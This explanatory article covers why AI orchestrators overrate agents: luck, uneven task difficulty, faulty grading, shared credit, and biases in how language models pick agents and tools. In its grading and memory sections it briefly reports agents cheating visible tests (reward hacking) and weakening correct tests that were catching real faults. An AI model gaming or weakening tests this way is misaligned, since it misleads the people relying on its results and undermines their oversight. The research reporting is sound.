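# How AI orchestrators come to route tasks to overrated agents, and how scoring can correct it

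## How an orchestrator chooses an agent, and what it means for one to be overrated

An orchestrator is an AI system, usually a large language model, that splits a job into subtasks and decides which of several agents does each one. An agent is a model together with its instructions and its tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. Developers build systems this way because models differ in skill, speed and price, and several agents can work on a job at once. To choose well, the orchestrator needs a reasonably accurate record of what each agent can do. That record comes from past results, ratings or written descriptions, all of which can mislead. If an agent looks better on the record than it is, the orchestrator will give it work that another agent would do better, or just as well for less money.

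Suppose a user reports that an online shop charges sales tax twice on orders with a discount code. An orchestrator might create three subtasks: find the code that computes the tax, correct it, and run the tests. Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, can divide work similarly. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* lists a built-in agent for fast, read-only code search, and explains that one agent may have permission only to read files while another may edit them. Anthropic's documentation also includes an example "test-runner" agent, which runs the tests after a change and fixes what fails.

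The coding agent cannot start until the search agent has found the right file. In *E³-Orch* (2026), which trains an orchestrator by trial and error, a subtask starts once the subtasks it depends on have finished, and independent subtasks run in parallel. The orchestrator then combines the results and either plans another round or gives a final answer.

A router is simpler than an orchestrator because it sends each query to one model from a pool. In the tax example, it would pass the whole bug report to a single model. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) argues that routers miss the parallel structure of complex tasks because they commit to one model per query. An orchestrator can also use a router to choose the agent for each subtask.

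*SkillOrchestra* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a set of tools, while *AOrchestra* (2026) also includes the instruction and context the agent receives. The wider definition is safer here because two agents can run on the same model and still differ greatly in how often they succeed, so a record of the model alone may not describe either of them accurately.

### One assignment, step by step

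*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete cycle for assigning tasks and simulates it with 20 agents and a set of household tasks. First, a language model reads a description of the subtask and tags it with the skills it needs, chosen from a fixed list of ten. For the coding part of the tax bug, suitable tags might be "Python" and "billing".

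Next the system scores each agent by adding its average proficiency in the required skills to its reputation and subtracting its current workload, with a weight on each term. Suppose the weights on proficiency and reputation are both 1, and each waiting task subtracts 0.1. An agent with proficiency 0.8, reputation 0.6 and two tasks waiting scores 1.20. A second agent with proficiency 0.7, reputation 0.75 and one task waiting scores 1.35. The second agent ranks higher although it is less proficient in the required skills, because its general reputation is higher and its queue is shorter.

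To assign the subtask, Qi and colleagues turn the totals into probabilities with a formula that favours higher totals. In this example, the rival would get the subtask about 54% of the time. They present this as leaving room to try other agents, but their written algorithm takes the agent with the highest probability, so the runner-up does not get the subtask. Whether the system assigns by probability or takes the top agent determines whether it ever learns more about the runner-up.

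When the agent has finished, something has to grade the result. Qi and colleagues use a weighted mix of quality and speed. For a bug fix, the tests supply a grade, but it may reflect another agent's mistake. If the search agent pointed to the wrong file, the coding agent's change will fail however well it writes code. *ORACLE* (2026) describes the difficulty in general terms: one task may generate tens to hundreds of model requests, and its outcome becomes clear only when the whole task ends.

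In many jobs there is no answer key either. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026), a system that puts exam questions to three models and merges their answers, needs an answer key to update its scores. Zhou and Chan acknowledge that live use would require a substitute, such as a checking model or delayed feedback from users.

The last step is to update the record of the agent that did the work. The next subtask then starts from the new record.

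### What the record holds

The simplest record is a running average, which is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. *SkillOrchestra* keeps a similar record, counting each agent's successes and failures on each skill, along with an estimate of cost. A running average gives every result equal weight, so each new result changes it less as attempts accumulate. An agent with 40 successes in 50 attempts has a score of 0.80, and one more failure lowers it only to 0.784.

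Qi and colleagues instead use an exponential moving average, which gives recent results more weight:

new score = λ × old score + (1 − λ) × latest result

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the old score in each update. If an agent has a score of 0.80 and λ is 0.9, a failure, which counts as 0, lowers the score to 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. A success, which counts as 1, then raises it to 0.9 × 0.72 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.748. The failure lowers the score by 0.08 and the success raises it by only 0.028, because a high score is further from 0 than from 1.

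Raising λ makes the score steadier but slower to reflect a real change in the agent. Unlike a running average, the score keeps fluctuating however many results come in. Zhou and Chan use the same formula but apply their weight to the newest result, so their 0.1 corresponds to 0.9 here.

Some records are written in prose. According to the review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (2026), an orchestrator's long-term memory holds assessments of its agents' capability, speed and reliability. In *ProgRouter* (2026), the coordinating model consults written ledgers on the state of the work when it revises its plans and reassigns subtasks. Notes can hold detail that a number cannot, such as "slow on large files". But no formula fixes how much one failure should count, so its weight depends on how the model reads the notes each time.

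An agent's own description is weaker evidence because it need not reflect any results. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude uses each agent's description to decide when to delegate, and an earlier version suggests adding phrases such as "use PROACTIVELY" to encourage more delegation. A developer can therefore change how much work an agent gets by rewording its description, without changing how well the agent performs. In Qi and colleagues' system, agents also declare figures for their own skills when they join, but graded results are then used to revise those figures.

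Public ratings come from outside the orchestrator. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss registries that would list agents' skills, past activity and completion rates. They distinguish reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which is a private judgement about a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of what a high-stakes task requires.

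### When an agent is overrated

The standard for judging these records is the agent's true success rate, meaning the share of subtasks of a given kind that it would complete correctly if it received many of them. Nobody observes this rate directly. An agent is overrated when its reputation score exceeds its true success rate on the kind of subtask at hand by enough to win work that another agent would do better, or equally well at a lower price. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "trust calibration" for matching the trust in an agent to its true capabilities. Overrating is a calibration failure in which trust is too high.

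The comparison makes sense only if the score is on the same scale as a success rate, and often it is not. In the simulation by Qi and colleagues, the agents' reputations averaged 0.488 at the end, while the average success rate over the run was about 87%. If 0.488 were read as a success rate, the agents would seem badly underrated. Such scores may still rank agents correctly, but they have to be converted to the scale of a success rate before they can show whether an agent is overrated.

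Sorting subtasks into kinds also requires deciding how finely to divide them. *SkillOrchestra* splits a skill in two when an agent's results on it vary widely, and merges two skills when agents perform alike on both. In a test on 100 research questions, the version with fine-grained skills scored 85.0% and the version without them scored 80.4%. This gap of four or five questions is only modest evidence for finer categories. Finer categories also leave fewer results in each, which makes each score less certain.

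In the simplest case, the agent is worse than its score. The coding agent's recorded success rate is 80%, but over many similar bugs it would fix only 60%. Better evidence about that agent would correct the mistake.

A good agent can also be wrong for the subtask. *SkillOrchestra* gives the example of a coding query that requires checking logical constraints. If the orchestrator mistakes it for a numerical approximation problem, it may choose a specialist in numerical work. Every recorded score could be accurate, and the orchestrator could still choose the wrong agent because it misdescribed the subtask. A single overall score can also lead to a poor match, because success on many easy searches can raise an agent's standing for difficult edits.

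How often this happens depends on how specialised agents are, and the evidence on that is mixed. Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, assume that no single model is best at everything. On one programming problem, their trained orchestrator assigned the algorithm to one model and the Python code to another. Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested that assumption on 26 models. They first predicted each result from one ability number per model and one difficulty number per question. Adding eight more dimensions of skill reduced the prediction error only from 0.27 to 0.24, which suggests that most models are similarly good or bad at all kinds of questions.

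That result is about models answering single questions, but agents differ in more than their models. A search agent with read-only access has a true success rate of zero at editing files, whichever model it runs on. So mismatches between agents and subtasks probably come more from tools, permissions and instructions than from models.

Finally, an agent can be good but needlessly expensive. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash came within 1.6 percentage points of Anthropic's Opus 5, the most accurate model they tested, at 96% lower cost. Choosing Opus 5 for everything would mean paying about 25 times as much for roughly 16 more correct answers in every thousand. That is probably needless for a routine search, but it may not be for a change to a billing system, where a wrong answer could do more harm.

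A small exaggeration in the record is enough to cause this kind of waste. If the record shows a gap of five points where the real gap is 1.6, an orchestrator that weighs accuracy against price may pay for an advantage that mostly does not exist. Orchestrators can also overspend when the record is accurate. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that existing routers call the strongest model more often as the budget grows, even where cheaper ones do comparably well. Even perfectly accurate success scores will not fix overspending if the selection rule gives too little weight to price.

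### Learning from the agents that get the work

After an assignment, an orchestrator normally sees only what the chosen agent did, which is called partial feedback. Another coding agent might have fixed the tax bug in half the time, but the record won't show that. Qi and colleagues' system uses partial feedback, updating only the agent that did the task. With full feedback, the orchestrator sees how every agent would have done. Zhou and Chan come close to this in their default setting, where all three models work on every question and the system can check each one's answer. This takes three sets of model calls for one answer, so they also consider a variant that calls only the two highest-scoring models.

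An orchestrator can learn about the other agents with fewer resources through exploration, which means giving some subtasks to agents that do not currently look best. Under a common rule called ε-greedy, the orchestrator usually picks the agent with the highest score but, with a small probability ε, picks another at random. Exploration gives up some reward now to gain information. Regret is the total reward the orchestrator missed compared with a stated benchmark, such as always using the best single agent.

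Suppose two coding agents cost the same, but agent A succeeds on 60% of subtasks and agent B on 80%, and the orchestrator isn't given either success rate. Over 100 subtasks, A alone would complete 60 on average and B alone 80, so always using A means a regret of 20. An orchestrator that gives A a tenth of the subtasks and B the rest has a regret of only 2.

It is hard for the orchestrator to find out which agent to favour. Suppose each gets one trial subtask. The chance that B succeeds and A fails is 32%, the chance that they tie is 56%, and the chance that A succeeds and B fails is 12% (0.6 × 0.2). Giving each agent ten trials raises the chance that B is ahead to about 78%, mostly by breaking ties, but A is still ahead about 10% of the time.

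Suppose that, by bad luck, A succeeds on its single trial and B fails. A running average then gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, so A is heavily overrated. A moving average that starts both agents at 0.5, with λ at 0.9, gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. A's score is then below its true success rate, so A is not overrated, but B is so underrated that A still gets the next subtask. If the orchestrator always picks the agent with the higher score, it may never try B again, which is lock-out.

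## How an agent's record comes to overstate its ability

A single lucky trial can put the worse of two agents ahead. In a larger pool, at least one agent is likely to have a lucky run, and an orchestrator that picks the highest score will tend to pick that agent. An agent's score can also exceed its true success rate if it gets easier work than other agents, receives passing grades for wrong answers, or gets credit for another agent's repairs.

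### Luck and the highest score

Suppose ten coding agents each have a true success rate of 70%, and each attempts five subtasks. If the attempts are independent, an agent's chance of a perfect record is 0.7⁵, or about 16.8%, and its chance of failing at least once is about 83.2%. The chance that all ten agents fail at least once is 0.832¹⁰, or about 16%. There is therefore about an 84% chance that at least one agent scores 100%, 30 percentage points above its true rate.

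Over many repetitions, the top score among the ten agents would average about 97%. If the orchestrator chose an agent before the trials, that agent's score would average 70%, so no agent's score is biased when taken alone. The bias comes from choosing after the trials, because an agent is more likely to come first when luck has raised its score.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It does not require the agents to be equally good, and the argument is short. The winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best agent, or it would not have won. The best agent's score is right on average, and no agent has a higher true rate than the best one. So:

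average winning score ≥ best agent's true rate ≥ average true rate of the winner

The winning score is therefore too high on average whenever chance can put another agent ahead of the best one.

The exaggeration grows with the number of agents and shrinks with the number of trials per agent. With two agents, each with a true success rate of 70%, and five trials each, the top score averages 81%. With ten such agents and 50 trials each, it averages about 80%, and with 500 trials each about 73%. A developer who adds agents to a pool without testing each one more thoroughly therefore makes the top score less trustworthy. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but the corrected results still show that the expected disappointment is smaller when the true values lie further apart.

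When all ten agents are equally good, the exaggeration does no harm unless the lucky agent charges more. It does more harm when one agent really is better. Suppose nine agents have a true rate of 60% and the tenth has 80%, again with five trials each. At least one of the nine outscores the tenth 47% of the time. The tenth agent ties for first 36% of the time and is alone at the top only 17% of the time.

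Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates. One such adjustment is shrinkage, which pulls an agent's score towards the average of its pool. To apply it, the orchestrator has to know how many results each score is based on, which written notes may not include. "Has succeeded at every billing task" could describe two tasks or two hundred. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organisations learn from experience, reports that people often overlook this difference and also give too much weight to recent or striking events.

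### Easy work and hard work

More trials would remove most of the luck, but they would not help if the agents received different work. Suppose two coding agents have these records:

| Agent | Easy subtasks | Hard subtasks | All subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84 of 100 (84%) |
| B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

B is better at both kinds of subtask, yet its overall score is 25 points lower because 80 of its 100 subtasks were hard and only 10 of A's were. If each agent had received 50 of each kind, A would have completed 60% and B 72.5%. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A less lopsided split could also produce it here. With A's work unchanged, B would score lower than A whenever fewer than about 76% of B's subtasks were easy.

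An orchestrator could create such a record just by sending its hardest bugs to the agent it considers strongest. If it divided ten times as many subtasks in the same way, the percentages would be the same, and the orchestrator would only become more confident in them.

A's 84% accurately describes its record but overstates how well it will do on hard subtasks. If the orchestrator assigned the next 100 hard subtasks by overall score, A would get them all and complete about 30, while B would have completed about 50. Scoring easy and hard subtasks separately, or adjusting each result for difficulty, would show that B is better at the hard ones, provided that the orchestrator can tell which subtasks are hard.

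Differences in difficulty between real kinds of task are large enough to reverse a ranking of agents. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, gave four of Google's Gemma 4 models the same 51,689 questions and requests from six collections. The largest model outscored the smallest on all six. But the smallest earned full marks on 79% of the problems in one programming collection, while the largest earned them on only 53% of a collection of chat requests. If a router had sent the programming problems to the smallest model and the chat requests to the largest, the smallest would have had the better overall record.

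### Mistakes in grading

Those marks came from a judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, with 2 meaning correct and complete. Garg and Sagtani could check their judge on two multiple-choice tests with answer keys, MMLU (many subjects) and MedQA (medicine). The table compares the share of answers that earned 2 points with the share that matched the key. Model size is in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

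| Model size | MMLU, judge | MMLU, answer key | MedQA, judge | MedQA, answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.4% | 53.2% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.3% | 62.1% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 26 billion | 54.5% | 77.0% | 84.4% | 78.4% |
| 31 billion | 58.3% | 82.1% | 88.8% | 83.3% |

On MMLU, the judge scored every model too low, by about 11 points for the smallest and 24 for the largest. On MedQA, it scored the two smaller models too low, by about 5 and 8 points, and the two larger ones too high, by about 6 points each. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount therefore can't correct these scores, because the error depends on both the model and the subject.

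The judge also changed the gaps between models, which matter most for routing. On MedQA, the largest model led the smallest by 51 points under the judge's scoring but by 40 under the answer key, so an orchestrator relying on the judge would pay too much for the largest model. On MMLU, the judge shrank the lead from 29 points to 16. It didn't overrate any model there in absolute terms, but it made the small models look closer to the large ones than they are, so an orchestrator would probably send them work that the large models are more likely to get right.

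Garg and Sagtani suggest that the larger models write confident, well-organised medical prose, and that the judge rewarded it even when the chosen answer was wrong. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the style of the answers while keeping the content fixed. The judge was also the 26-billion-parameter model from the test with its reasoning mode switched on, so it may have favoured answers like its own. But it scored the 31-billion-parameter model almost as generously, so favouring itself can't be the whole explanation.

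Agents built on the same or similar models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) note in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, which applies ideas from research on human organisations to AI agents. A judge built on the same model as the agent it scores, or a similar one, is therefore less likely to catch the agent's mistakes.

Part of the disagreement on MMLU comes from how the comparison was made. Garg and Sagtani left out answers when their program could not extract a letter, and the smallest model produced more of these than the largest (12.4% against 5.4%). Counting them as wrong would cut the judge's error from 11 points to about 4 for the smallest model, but only from 24 to about 19 for the largest. The judge also marked many unfinished answers, because a length limit cut off 65% of the responses on MMLU and 57% on MedQA. Such a limit can make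 a wordy agent look less able than it is, which makes a brief one look better by comparison.

They also caution that a judge and an answer key measure different things, since the judge gives credit for reasoning and completeness. If a user wants a good explanation, a correct multiple-choice answer with an incomplete argument may deserve less than full marks, but giving full marks to a wrong medical answer is harder to defend.

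A little algebra shows which agents gain from a careless grader. Let p be an agent's true success rate, m the share of its good work that the grader fails, and f the share of its bad work that the grader passes. Then:

recorded success rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

Suppose the grader fails 5% of good work and passes 20% of bad work. An agent with a true success rate of 80% gets a recorded rate of 80%, because the two errors cancel. An agent with a true rate of 60% gets 65%. The weaker agent benefits more because it produces more bad work for the grader to pass by mistake. If its bad work is unusually persuasive, so that the grader passes 60% of it, its recorded rate rises to 81%, above the better agent's 80%.

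Good prose usually has less effect on automated tests, but an agent can cheat on them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. If the record counts only passes, each successful cheat counts as a success. Human graders would catch some of this cheating, but people who rate work often come to give nearly everyone high marks.

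### Credit for another agent's work

An agent's score can be too high even when every grade is correct, if only the finished job is graded. In the tax example, suppose the coding agent gets the correction right 60% of the time, and the agent that runs the tests fixes the code in half of the remaining cases. The user then gets working code 80% of the time. If the orchestrator credits each finished job to the coding agent, that agent's score will approach 80%, which is 20 points above its own success rate. The error shows up only when the coding agent works without the testing agent.

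Dividing the credit equally would not solve this. If every agent on the team is scored on the job's result, each agent's score approaches the team's success rate, whatever the agent contributed, and so depends heavily on its teammates. Suppose there is no testing agent, and a job succeeds only if both the search and the correction are right. A coding agent with a true rate of 75%, paired with a search agent that is right 95% of the time, will have a score of about 71%. A better coding agent, at 85%, will have a score of about 60% if its search agent is right only 70% of the time. Both scores are too low, but the worse coding agent has the higher one and will get the next job.

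Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, call this the credit assignment problem. The reward comes after many actions, and the system has to work out which of them led to it.

A strong team makes the problem harder. If the testing agent repaired nine out of ten failures, a coding agent with a true success rate of 60% would finish 96% of jobs and one with 80% would finish 98%, so a 20-point difference would shrink to two. It would take about 80 bugs each to reliably tell the two coding agents apart by checking their own work, and more than a thousand each by looking only at finished jobs.

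Levitt and March describe the same problem in human organisations and call it superstitious learning. People feel strongly that they have learned something but are wrong about which actions led to which results. This is likely when times are so good, or targets so low, that almost any approach would succeed. The organisation then credits whatever it happened to be doing and stops trying alternatives. An orchestrator with an excellent testing agent is in a similar position, because nearly any coding agent will appear to deserve more work.

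Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or on circumstances. If an orchestrator builds its record from the agents' own reports, those reports may be slanted the same way.

### Wrong lessons from success and failure

The best statistical evidence on superstitious learning comes from banks. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, argues that people can go wrong before they ask what caused a result, because they may not know whether the result was good. Managers who cannot tell how well their past acquisitions went may treat the number they have made as a sign of skill, so that their confidence grows faster than their competence.

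To test this, Zollo surveyed large American banks and analysed 167 acquisitions that 29 of them made between 1986 and 1995. Zollo measured success by the buyer's share return over 36 months, compared with the return on similar companies. The more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse the next one turned out.

Luck alone could explain that finding. A bank whose earlier deals had gone unusually well would tend to do less well next time, just as the top scorer among ten equal agents would. So Zollo looked for a second sign of superstition and found that the relationship grew stronger as banks made more acquisitions. The relationship was weaker in banks that had written down what they learned, for example in manuals and reviews of past deals, and in banks whose acquisitions had been more varied.

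This is reasonable evidence that experience can make people overconfident, but the sample is small, and a bank's share price over three years depends on much besides one acquisition. Most orchestrators also get clearer results. A coding agent's work passes or fails its tests, even if the tests are imperfect. The parallel is closer for jobs such as writing a research summary, where quality is harder to judge and an agent that has finished many jobs can appear to have done them well.

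Lattimer and colleagues report that superstitious learning also occurs in AI agents. A related failure has been easier to establish in agents that keep notes between sessions. In *The Memory Trap*, Lampinen (2026) compared six leading models with and without such notes. Agents whose users had asked them to skip confirmation during minor coding chores later skipped confirmation and checking in high-stakes simulated tasks. Agents that had made notes while properly repairing outdated tests later weakened correct tests that were catching real faults.

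In both cases, agents applied a sensible lesson from one kind of task to another, where it did harm. Lampinen traced the problem to both how agents wrote their notes and how they later acted on them. The experiments concerned agents' own conduct, so they do not show that orchestrators misjudge other agents in this way. But an orchestrator could make the same error if it wrote "the coding agent's changes need no review" after a week of trivial fixes, then relied on that note for harder changes.

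People can also draw the wrong lesson from a failure if they blame the wrong agent. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 people playing a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Each player divided five aircraft between the two tasks over up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. Results depended mainly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent aircraft to defend late and a few at a time.

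After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they didn't change their defence, which mattered more. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser, but they infer the blame from changes in play. They also suggest that players may instead have reacted to a loss by holding aircraft in reserve. Still, an orchestrator that behaved like these players would lower the attack adviser's score for losses that came mostly from the defence, and the defence adviser would keep a higher score than it deserved.

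Orchestrators do have one advantage over banks and naval commanders. As Lattimer and colleagues note, developers can return AI agents to an earlier state and run them again with something changed. Rerunning the coding agent on the same tax bugs without the testing agent would show that the coding agent succeeds 60% of the time, not 80%. However, the coding agent has to do the work twice.

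## What language-model orchestrators and trained routers give too much weight

An orchestrator with an accurate record can still make a bad assignment if it misreads the record or acts on it poorly. In experiments, language models and trained routers often rely too heavily on an early success, a quick offer, the wording of a description or a model's general standing. Most of these experiments used simpler setups than an orchestrator with a pool of agents, and some used models that are now two years old.

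### Early success and repetition

In a bandit game, a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and, like an orchestrator, gets only partial feedback. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of Google models from 2024, on such games. In one version, the model read a list of coloured buttons and the payoffs of its past presses, and had 50 presses to collect as much as it could.

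The models stopped trying new buttons too soon. With ten buttons, the smallest model (2 billion parameters) tried four on average, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried between six and seven. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. When they had to choose without first reasoning in writing, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. Schmied and colleagues call this greediness, meaning that the model keeps choosing the best option it has seen so far, even if it has tried only a few. An orchestrator that explored ten coding agents as the larger models did would never try three or four of them, perhaps including the best.

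The smallest model also tended to repeat the most frequent action in its history, which Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. They wrote histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button as much as 96% of the time, even when that button gave low rewards. The largest did so only 14% of the time, but it was still greedy. In an orchestrator, frequency bias could reinforce itself, because an agent that gets more work also appears more often in the log.

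The largest model had a different weakness, which was that it often failed to act on its own correct calculations. Schmied and colleagues told it to follow a standard bandit rule, which adds a bonus to options with few trials, and to press the button with the highest total. It correctly calculated which button to press 87% of the time, but in those cases it pressed that button only 21% of the time and usually pressed the best of those it had already tried (58% in the paper's results, 64% in its introduction). A sound written explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model like this acted on it. A developer could avoid the problem by having ordinary code make the final choice from the model's calculation.

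Having the models try every button once at the start helped more than any other remedy. It brought the largest model close to the bandit rule's results. So the largest model could use a complete record fairly well, but it did not gather one on its own.

Training also improves results, but it can make lock-out more common. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two sizes of Qwen 2.5, another 2024 model family, on games with five options. They showed the model how often it had tried each option and the average payoff, much like the record an orchestrator might keep. They trained on games of 50 choices and tested on games of 300. These are their results for the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters:

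| Chooser | Chose the best option | Average payoff | Never chose the best option after choice 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.1% | 0.79 | 0% of games |
| Trained on payoffs | 79.8% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| Trained on worked examples of the bandit rule | 81.3% | 1.05 | 6.2% |
| Trained with a reward for matching the rule's choices | 85.7% | 1.05 | 9.4% |
| The bandit rule itself | 80.6% | 1.04 | 4.7% |
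| Always greedy | 71.7% | 1.01 | 25.0% |

Training raised the average payoff, and so lowered regret, but the trained models sometimes abandoned the best option for good, which the untrained model never did. Each row covers 64 games, so 9.4% is six games and 4.7% is three. The rise from zero to six is unlikely to be chance, but the differences between training methods could be. The model that chose the best option most often overall also abandoned it for good most often. A developer who compared only average results would probably pick that model and not notice this failure.

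Chen and colleagues trace the problem to what the training rewarded. The bandit rule explores early in a game and later mostly picks the option with the highest average, so a model can earn most of the reward for matching the rule by always picking that option. In its written reasoning, the trained model almost always used an altered version of the rule, in which an option's bonus depends only on how often the model has tried that option. In the original, the bonus also grows with the total number of choices, so the rule eventually returns to a neglected option. For an option tried twice, the original bonus rises from 0.70 after 50 choices to 0.84 after 300, while the altered bonus stays at 0.37.

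### First offers and descriptions

Models can favour one option over another before they have any results to compare. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which assistant agents bought restaurant meals or contractors' services from agents representing businesses. Each assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with some, received proposals and paid for one. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

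Every model favoured the proposal that arrived first, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. The order of the search results affected the stronger models much less. Given three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often, while the small Qwen3-4B chose the one listed third in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

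Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants accept the first satisfactory offer without comparing it with later ones. This does little harm when offers are similar and more when they vary. An orchestrator that asks agents to bid for a subtask could likewise reward speed over quality. A simple program could prevent this by holding all bids until a deadline.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o as the assistant, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. These markets involved no learning from history, so it is unclear whether a record of bad meals would have outweighed the advantage of answering first.

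Models usually choose tools by reading their descriptions, much as Claude chooses agents. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models chose among tools that do the same job. The models ranged from GPT-3.5-turbo, then more than two years old, to DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in 2025. The researchers assembled ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran each request five times, rotating the list so that every tool came first once.

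Without bias, each of the five tools would receive 20% of the requests. The researchers measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to another tool to produce that even split. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the average was 37%, which is as lopsided as one tool receiving 57% of the requests and the other four sharing the rest. DeepSeek's model had weaker preferences among tools (25%) but a stronger preference for certain positions in the list (50%). Most of the models favoured the same tools, so a developer could not rely on a second model to cancel the first one's bias.

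The best predictor of a tool's popularity was how closely its description matched the request, though all the features that Blankenstein and colleagues measured explained less than 40% of the variation between them. Replacing the most popular tool's description with random text shifted about 42% of Gemini's choices. Qwen3-8B went from choosing one tool 0.6% of the time to 12.8% after extra training on text full of that tool's details. An orchestrator might likewise favour an agent that its training data mentioned often, regardless of how well that agent performs.

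A tool's listing also strongly affects whether newer models choose it. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) tested five 2026 models in August and September, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The researchers changed one part of a tool's listing at a time without changing what the tool did. Descriptions that explained the tool's inputs or outputs had a clear effect in 21 of 30 comparisons, each time making models choose the tool more often.

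The names and layout of a tool's inputs usually mattered even more. When two email tools differed only in the name of the address field, the models chose the one that used "recipient_id" instead of "to" 1% to 10% of the time. When the name was "receiver" instead of "to", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" sounds like an identifier, not an email address. If so, avoiding that tool was a sensible response to a misleading label. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the disadvantage.

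Blankenstein and colleagues found that changes to the inputs mattered least, but they scrambled only the explanations of the inputs. Li and colleagues changed the names and layout, so the two results do not really conflict.

List order hardly affected the stronger models in the simulated market, but it was decisive in one of Li and colleagues' tests. When two tools for placing orders differed only in their names, each of the five models chose the first one listed at least 92% of the time. The results may differ because an assistant in the market could talk to several businesses before deciding, while a model in this test had to pick a tool at once, with its reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Neither study tested this explanation.

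List order did not affect the choice when the tools differed in a way that mattered for the task. When a user wanted to copy someone in on an email, all five models always chose the only tool that could do it, even when it was listed second. Order and wording therefore matter most when the options look equally suitable, which is also when past results would be most useful. Neither study of tools gave the models past results.

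Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model list the tools that can do the job and then picking one at random. In their test, Qwen3-14B found 89% of the suitable tools and almost never included an unsuitable one. Applied to agents, this method would also give every suitable agent some work and build up its record. But a random choice ignores real differences in success rate, so it makes more sense when there are few recorded results than when there are many.

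### General standing

Trained routers learn from past results, but they can still rely too much on how good a model is in general. *When LLM Routers Overpay* examines this problem mainly on RouterBench, a 2024 collection of saved answers and prices from 11 models. GPT-4, released in 2023, is the strongest and most expensive of them. With a large enough budget, several routers sent nearly every question to GPT-4. An oracle that knew every model's result in advance and chose, for each question, the cheapest model among those that did best used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of questions.

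No real router could match that oracle, because the oracle also benefits from lucky guesses. RouterBench includes several multiple-choice tests. If ten cheaper models each guessed independently at a question with four options, at least one would be right 94% of the time, and the oracle would pick a model that guessed right. It also sends any question that every model gets wrong to the cheapest model. The gap between 20% and nearly 100% therefore overstates how much a better router could save.

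A router overpays only when it picks an expensive model over a cheaper one that is equally good. On RouterBench, models with different prices did equally well on 94.7% of questions. The figure was only 14.2% on another dataset, MixInstruct, which grades answers on a continuous scale, so favoring expensive models wastes less money there.

To find where the preference comes from, the paper splits a router's score for each model into two parts:

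score on this question = the model's average score + an adjustment for this question

Suppose a strong model averages 0.80 and a cheap one 0.60, and both would answer an easy question correctly. If the router adds 0.05 to the strong model's score and 0.15 to the cheap one's, the totals are 0.85 and 0.75. The router still sends the question to the strong model, because the cheap model's larger adjustment is too small to make up for its lower average.

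The next table gives the percentage of cases in which four kinds of router chose the more expensive of two equally good models. It compares the full score with each of its parts used alone.

| Kind of router | Full score | Average only | Adjustment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts each model's quality | 97.6% | 98.6% | 46.0% |
| Looks up similar past questions | 78.8% | 94.8% | 47.7% |
| Learns from comparisons between models | 81.6% | 92.6% | 49.4% |
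| Predicts which model will win | 53.0% | 56.6% | 48.4% |

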